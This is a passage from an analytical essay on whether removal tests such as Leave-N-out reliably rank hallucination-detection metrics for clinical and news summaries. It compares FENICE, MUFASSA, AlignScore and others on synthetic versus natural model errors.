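Clinical experiments by Fox and colleagues suggest that this makes the task easier. Their judges were much better at recognizing notes with added or altered statements than notes with missing facts, and a removal test also leaves a statement in the note that the transcript doesn't support. The comparison is imperfect because 107 of their 202 added-or-altered cases changed an existing statement. Those errors may contradict the transcript, while after a clean removal the transcript just doesn't mention the fact.

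*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows why false alarms matter when comparing how well models find wrong items and missing ones. Models reviewed sets of acceptable answers that contained a wrong item or lacked a correct one. Smaller models were six to seven times better at finding wrong items than missing ones. For a leading model, the ratio was only about 1.4 to 1.5, but that model also suggested additions to sets that were already complete. After subtracting these false alarms, there was no reliable sign that it could find missing items.

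To test whether a metric misses gaps in the source, a researcher could replace each removed passage with "[inaudible]", which is normal in a transcript. If the score falls much more than it does after an unmarked removal, the metric may be failing to detect unmarked gaps. The marker itself might also lower the score, so the researcher needs a control version in which the same number of markers replace irrelevant remarks.

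### When the metric resembles the test

Some metrics are trained on examples made in almost the same way as those in a removal test. *MiniCheck*'s training data, for instance, includes passages from which researchers removed supporting sentences. This is a reasonable way to teach a model what support means, but the model may also learn to recognize the effects of deletion. To measure how much these examples help, a researcher could train the same model with and without them, then test both versions on removed facts and on errors made by models. If the examples improve results only on removed facts, the metric has mostly learned to do well on the removal test.

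Other metrics, such as CoCo, remove information from the source every time they calculate a score, and score words in the summary by how much less probable they become without that information. *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces MUFASSA, which uses the same approach but alters the source in several ways.

MUFASSA alters the source differently depending on the type of word. For names, it masks all the names in the source. For verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, it shuffles the source's words. For most other words, it replaces the source with an empty document. The summary's score is the average of its words' scores.

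One example summary mentions "Scottish Labour leader Kezia Dugdale". The model gives "Kezia" a probability of 0.924 with the full article and 0.949 with the names masked, so the word's score, the difference between the two, is −0.025. The model can evidently guess the first name without the article. The subtraction therefore helps to control for prior knowledge, and a removal test should reward metrics that do this.

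Cao and colleagues tested MUFASSA on 2,353 model-written news summaries with human labels. Its average AUC was 67.0% (chance is 50%), compared with 66.5% for both QuestEval and SummaC and 63.8% for CoCo. When MUFASSA used an empty document for every word, its AUC was 66.1%, so the more careful alterations added only 0.9 percentage points.

MUFASSA's similarity to the test wouldn't guarantee a good result. Suppose "hypertension" has a probability of 0.60 with Mr Hill's transcript and 0.05 with an empty one. When an editor removes the diagnosis from the transcript, the 0.60 falls to about 0.05, and the word's score drops from 0.55 to about zero. This is the correct response, but it lowers the average score of a 480-word note by only about 0.001. The metric also undervalues supported words that are easy to guess. If "male" has a probability of 0.5 without any source, its score can't exceed 0.5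 even when the transcript clearly supports it.

A judge can have a different advantage if it uses the same model as the editor. BN and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to build Leave-N-out and to judge the notes. If the model splits facts the same way both times, its error count will be closer to N. It may also repeat its own mistakes. For example, if it doesn't connect lisinopril with hypertension, it may leave the drug in the transcript when editing, then report the diagnosis as unsupported when judging. The result agrees with N even though the transcript still contains a strong clue to the diagnosis.

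FENICE doesn't use Claude and had the highest correlation, so any such advantage wasn't enough to put the Claude-based judges ahead, though it could still have improved their results.

Fox and colleagues faced a similar objection. Their best pipeline lists the facts in a conversation and looks for each one in the note, which is also how they built their benchmark, with some of the same models. They give several reasons to think that the pipeline's success is real:

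- A simpler method with different prompts, in which a different model listed the facts, ordered 80.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with an average of 78.6% for the pipeline.
- The model that built the fact lists recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down independently.
- A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline disagreed with the best ordinary judge, without knowing which had said what, and sided with the pipeline every time.

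The simpler method makes it less likely that the prompts or the choice of model explain the result. But it also works by listing facts, so it can't rule out an advantage for that approach. The physician's verdicts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how the benchmark was built, but they cover only ten notes, and the physician was one of the paper's authors.

A more direct control is to have models from two families edit the same transcripts, then have both judge all the results. These correlations with N are invented:

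| | Edited by model A | Edited by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by model A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Judged by model B | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The average is 0.47 when the editor and judge are the same and 0.41 when they differ, so the advantage is 0.06. Comparing these averages cancels out any general difference in skill between the two judges, or in difficulty between the two sets of edits. If a researcher can use only one editor, it should come from a different family than any of the judges.

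## Do the results carry over to errors that models make themselves?

A removal test is useful to a hospital only if metrics that do well on it also catch the errors that models make when they write notes. BN and colleagues checked this with a second dataset. They had four language models summarise conversations between patients and clinicians, using prompts from simple to complex. Medical scribes then labelled the faulty statements.

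### What the scribes counted

The scribes used three labels: hallucination, inference and misunderstanding. BN and colleagues added the three together and called the total N, as they did with the number of removed facts in Leave-N-out. But the new N covers more. Suppose a model summarises a visit in which Mr Hill complains about his right knee and says that he takes lisinopril, but nobody mentions his blood pressure:

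| Statement in the model's note | What the transcript contains | Likely label | Could removing a fact create this error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Denies chest pain" | Nothing about chest pain | Hallucination | Yes |
| "Has hypertension" | A blood pressure drug, but no diagnosis | Inference | Only if the editor leaves a clue behind |
| "Left knee pain" | Pain in the right knee | Misunderstanding | No |

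This note has N = 3, but a clean removal test would cover only the chest pain. A metric that accepts "has hypertension" because it can be inferred from the lisinopril may be right, but it still loses credit here.

Adding the labels together can weaken a correlation. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.45 with the number of hallucinations and doesn't respond to the other two kinds of error. If the three counts are independent and vary equally, its correlation with the total is 0.45 ÷ √3, or 0.26.

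### Why did FENICE fall?

FENICE had the highest correlation of any metric on Leave-N-out, at 0.45, but its correlation on the natural errors was only 0.10. A hospital that chose the top metric on Leave-N-out would therefore have chosen one that did much worse on natural errors. The fact-alignment metrics that BN and colleagues built fell less, from 0.42–0.43 to 0.32–0.37. They conclude that results on removed facts don't reliably predict results on natural errors. They also say that their own detectors, which they developed on removed facts, generalize well, which is compatible with that conclusion.

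The natural dataset seems to be small, because its standard deviations of around 0.10 are about what 60 to 100 independent summaries would give. With that few summaries, a metric unrelated to the errors would typically get an absolute correlation of about 0.09, so FENICE's 0.10 is no better than chance. FENICE's drop of 0.35 is too large to be noise. Fact alignment's lead over FENICE is less certain, because a gap of 0.22 to 0.27 is less than two standard deviations if the two metrics' errors are independent.

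One possible cause of the drop is a narrower range of N. If a metric's slope and noise stay the same but the standard deviation of N halves, a correlation of 0.45 falls to about 0.24. But a range narrow enough to lower FENICE's correlation to 0.10 would have lowered fact alignment's to about 0.09, so something else must have affected FENICE more than fact alignment.

The editing could explain this. If FENICE was partly reacting to signs of rewriting in the transcripts, it would lose that advantage on unedited ones. The broader N could also favor fact alignment, which probably accepts fewer reasonable inferences than FENICE does.

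Length is another possibility, and a worrying one. FENICE averages its scores over the facts in a note, while alignment counts errors:

| | Facts | Unsupported facts | Perfect average | Perfect count | Count if a metric rejects every tenth fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 20 | 2 | 0.90 | 2 | 2 |
| Long note | 60 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 |

Because N is a count, this test makes the perfect average look useless and a metric that rejects every tenth fact, regardless of content, look perfect. Four models with simple and complex prompts probably wrote notes of very different lengths. A removal test avoids this problem within a document because the summary stays the same. The obvious control is to correlate N with the number of facts in each note. If the number of facts alone gives a correlation of 0.3, fact alignment's result isn't impressive.

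### News summaries

BN and colleagues also tested the metrics on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. AlignScore had the highest correlation there, 0.28, compared with 0.15 on Leave-N-out.

The form of the summaries seems to explain this better than the kind of error, since the errors in both datasets are mostly extrinsic. AlignScore gives one score per sentence, which suits a one-sentence news summary much better than a 48-sentence note full of short facts.

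XSum also provides little evidence about current models, because the summaries come from systems at least six years old. Huang and Lane (2026) warn in *SHAM-Bench* that errors from that period differ significantly from those of modern language models.

### Does one column predict the other?

BN and colleagues' results table has 19 rows, one for each metric or variant, so it is possible to correlate the Leave-N-out column with the natural-error column. The following figures are a new calculation from that table, not results from the paper:

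| Rows | Correlation between the columns | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 metrics and variants | 0.65 | 0.28 to 0.85 |
| Nine existing metrics | 0.14 | −0.58 to 0.74 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it seems that a removal test is a decent guide to natural errors, because the intervals assume that the 19 rows are independent, and ten of them are variants of a few designs by the same team. Two versions of fact alignment that differ only in how they match facts will score about the same as each other on each dataset, so each such pair makes the columns look more alike without adding much evidence.

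The second row doesn't show that the removal test fails, either, because its interval includes both strong positive and strong negative correlations. Noise in the natural-error column pulls the correlation towards zero. With only nine points, a single metric like FENICE, which is high in one column and low in the other, can change the correlation a lot. Both columns also contain absolute values, which may hide wrong signs.

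So the table can't settle the question, but it does show that the top metric on removed facts can do badly on natural errors, and that some metrics developed on removed facts can do reasonably well on them. The earlier GO FIGURE results were more discouraging, because the metrics that tracked inserted errors almost perfectly on average were barely able to track errors in model-written summaries.

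### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

In their October 2026 survey of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov distinguish three ways that errors get into a dataset:

- Natural errors arise when a model does its ordinary task, and annotators find them afterwards.
- Semi-natural errors also come from a model, but researchers arrange the conditions to make them likely. For the dataset PsiloQA, for example, researchers withheld the text that a model needed to answer a question.
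- Synthetic errors are ones that researchers create directly, by changing either the model's output or the evidence.

Leave-N-out is synthetic by this definition because an editor changes the evidence, even though the notes are unchanged. Asking a model to summarise the shortened transcript would produce semi-natural errors.

Belikova and Rykov warn that good results on synthetic errors don't necessarily transfer to natural ones, and that semi-natural datasets contain too many of the failures their conditions provoke. They also argue that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the labels, examples and scoring are similar enough. BN and colleagues' three datasets have different labels and examples, and their scoring shares only the correlation coefficient. Comparing how the metrics rank on each dataset is therefore safer than treating a drop from 0.43 to 0.35 as a sign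 that a metric works less well.

### Evidence from other tasks

The clearest evidence that constructed errors can be too easy comes from question answering. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, introduce TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 model-written answers in which people labelled the natural errors. They compared it with RAGTruth, which also has natural errors, and HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. These are the F1 scores:

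| Method | HaluEval (requested errors) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers agree | 87.0% | 34.2% | 61.4% |

The ranking of the metrics changes as well as their scores. SelfCheckGPT beat the prompted judge on HaluEval but was 27 points behind it on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on HaluEval and slightly worse than the judge on TRIVIA+.

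Some of the gap arises because F1 tends to be higher when errors are common, and half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+. If half of the TRIVIA+ answers had been unfaithful, the fine-tuned detector's hit and false-alarm rates would have given an F1 of about 75%, still far below 99.6%.

This shows that requested errors are easy to separate from correct answers, but it doesn't quite test transfer because the researchers trained a separate detector for each dataset. When Chen and colleagues mapped the answers by their numerical representations in a language model, HaluEval's wrong answers formed a separate group, while natural errors were mixed in with the correct answers. This should be less of a problem in a removal test because the summary is fixed, although the edited transcript can still give the error away.

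*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can locate real and inserted errors in image captions. Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 images, and annotators corrected its mistakes. Another model then inserted new errors into the corrected captions. The inserted errors were far easier to locate than the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 was 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4's was 0.45 and 0.07.

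Yet the models ranked in much the same order on inserted and real errors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.856 for F1. Wang and colleagues conclude that inserted errors can be used to compare models, but not to reliably predict how many real errors a model will find.

That conclusion is reasonable for large differences, but less so for small ones. The F1 scores on inserted errors range from 0.03 to 0.66, and much of the agreement probably comes from separating weak models from strong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.07 on real errors, but 0.09 and 0.45 respectively on inserted ones. All the real errors also come from Gemini 3 Pro, which may be poor at detecting its own mistakes. These models all do the same task with the same prompt, whereas the metrics tested on Leave-N-out work in completely different ways, so their rankings could change more.

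Training on constructed errors can also help with real ones. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on errors that a model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. The detector caught all 20 unsupported claims that annotators had found in 1,161 real reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. This produced about 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in 14 was correct. People wrote these reviews, so the result shows transfer to natural errors but not to errors that models make themselves.

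### Why transfer may fail

A removal test contains only one kind of error, unsupported details. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the labelled errors that a GPT-5-mini detector had missed entirely. It judged 64% to be labelling mistakes, so natural-error labels are noisy too. Of the remainder, about 40% were overgeneralizations and only about 31% were unsupported details. If Mr Hill says his knee hurts on stairs and the note says it hurts when he walks, removing facts from the transcript won't reproduce that overgeneralization.

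The frequency of errors matters because detectors can learn to flag errors at a particular rate. Huang and Lane tested a detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain hallucinations. It got the best sentence-level F1, 0.906, on a set of XSum summaries, 91% of which contained errors, by flagging nearly everything. On RAGTruth's summaries, where 3% of the words are hallucinated, it scored 0.092.

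Detectors trained on natural errors can also transfer badly to other datasets. One trained on RAGTruth's natural errors had a word-level F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth's own summaries but only 0.357 on the XSum set. A metric that transfers badly from removed facts to clinical notes might therefore transfer just as badly from one hospital's natural errors to another's.

Natural errors are also subtler, even within one category. Gemini 3 Pro found 63% of the inserted errors about spatial relations in DetailVerifyBench but only 9% of the real ones. Wang and colleagues point out that an inserted error is a local change to a correct text, while a real one is tied to how the model wrote the caption. Real errors are often things one would expect to be true. One caption mentions a Safari icon in the dock of a Mac screen, where there usually is one, and most of the models failed to detect the error. The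 clinical equivalent might be "denies chest pain" in the note of a patient whom nobody asked about it. A removal test takes out facts that the patient happened to mention, which may be much less predictable.

Finally, natural errors can depend on one another. *OptArgus* (2026), which covers errors in mathematical models written by AI, notes that one natural output may contain several interacting errors. If a model confuses Mr Hill with his father, it may wrongly record hypertension, a blood pressure drug and a plan to monitor his blood pressure. BN and colleagues, however, tried to choose independent facts for Leave-N-out.

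A metric's count is less stable when errors come in groups that it finds or misses together. Suppose a metric has a 50% chance of finding each of six independent errors. It finds three on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the errors come in two groups of three, and the metric finds either all or none of each group, the average is still three but the standard deviation rises to 2.1. The metric's correlation with N therefore falls, even though the metric finds as many errors on average.

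### Matching the test to observed errors

Researchers can make a removal test more realistic by first labelling a sample of natural errors from the models and prompts that a hospital uses. This sample can guide the choice of N. If 1.47% of sentences contained hallucinations, as in the clinicians' review of model-written notes, and the errors were independent, 49% of 48-sentence notes would have none, 35% would have one, and 16% would have two or more. A matched test would therefore consist mostly of versions with N between 0 and 2. Versions with N = 10 may help check that a metric responds at all, but hospitals shouldn't use them to choose which metric to buy.

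The kinds of fact can be matched by weighting, without any new edits:

expected detection rate = Σ (share of natural errors in category c × detection rate for removed facts in category c)

Suppose a metric detects 90% of removed ages and 40% of removed drugs. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall detection rate is 65%. If 80% of the natural errors concern drugs and the rest concern ages, the expected rate is only 50%. Leave-N-out's seven categories make it possible to reweight the results this way, as long as the natural errors are labeled with the same categories.

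Matching the subtlety of models' own errors is harder. One approach is to give a model the edited transcript, ask it for a new note, and see whether the note includes the removed fact. If it does, models tend to invent that fact, and it belongs in the test. But the model may also have inferred the fact from a clue that the editor missed, so someone has to check that the transcript makes the fact plausible without implying it.

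Wang and colleagues tried something similar by discarding inserted errors that a model could spot without seeing the image. Two rounds of filtering lowered GPT-5.2's F1 on the inserted errors from 0.63 to 0.43, and a third round made no difference. Its F1 on real errors was 0.05, so filtering closed only about a third of the gap between inserted and real errors.

An editor can imitate dependent errors by removing a diagnosis together with its drug and follow-up plan, and counting all three in N. Misunderstandings need a different method, such as changing "right knee" to "left knee" in the transcript, and should have their own score.

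Matching still relies on assumptions about what makes natural errors difficult, so the researcher should keep some labelled natural errors out of the design and use them to check the result. Using the same visits for both tests would also help. BN and colleagues' comparison changes the writer of the note, the kind of error and the range of N at once, so we can't tell which change caused FENICE to fall from 0.45 to 0.10.
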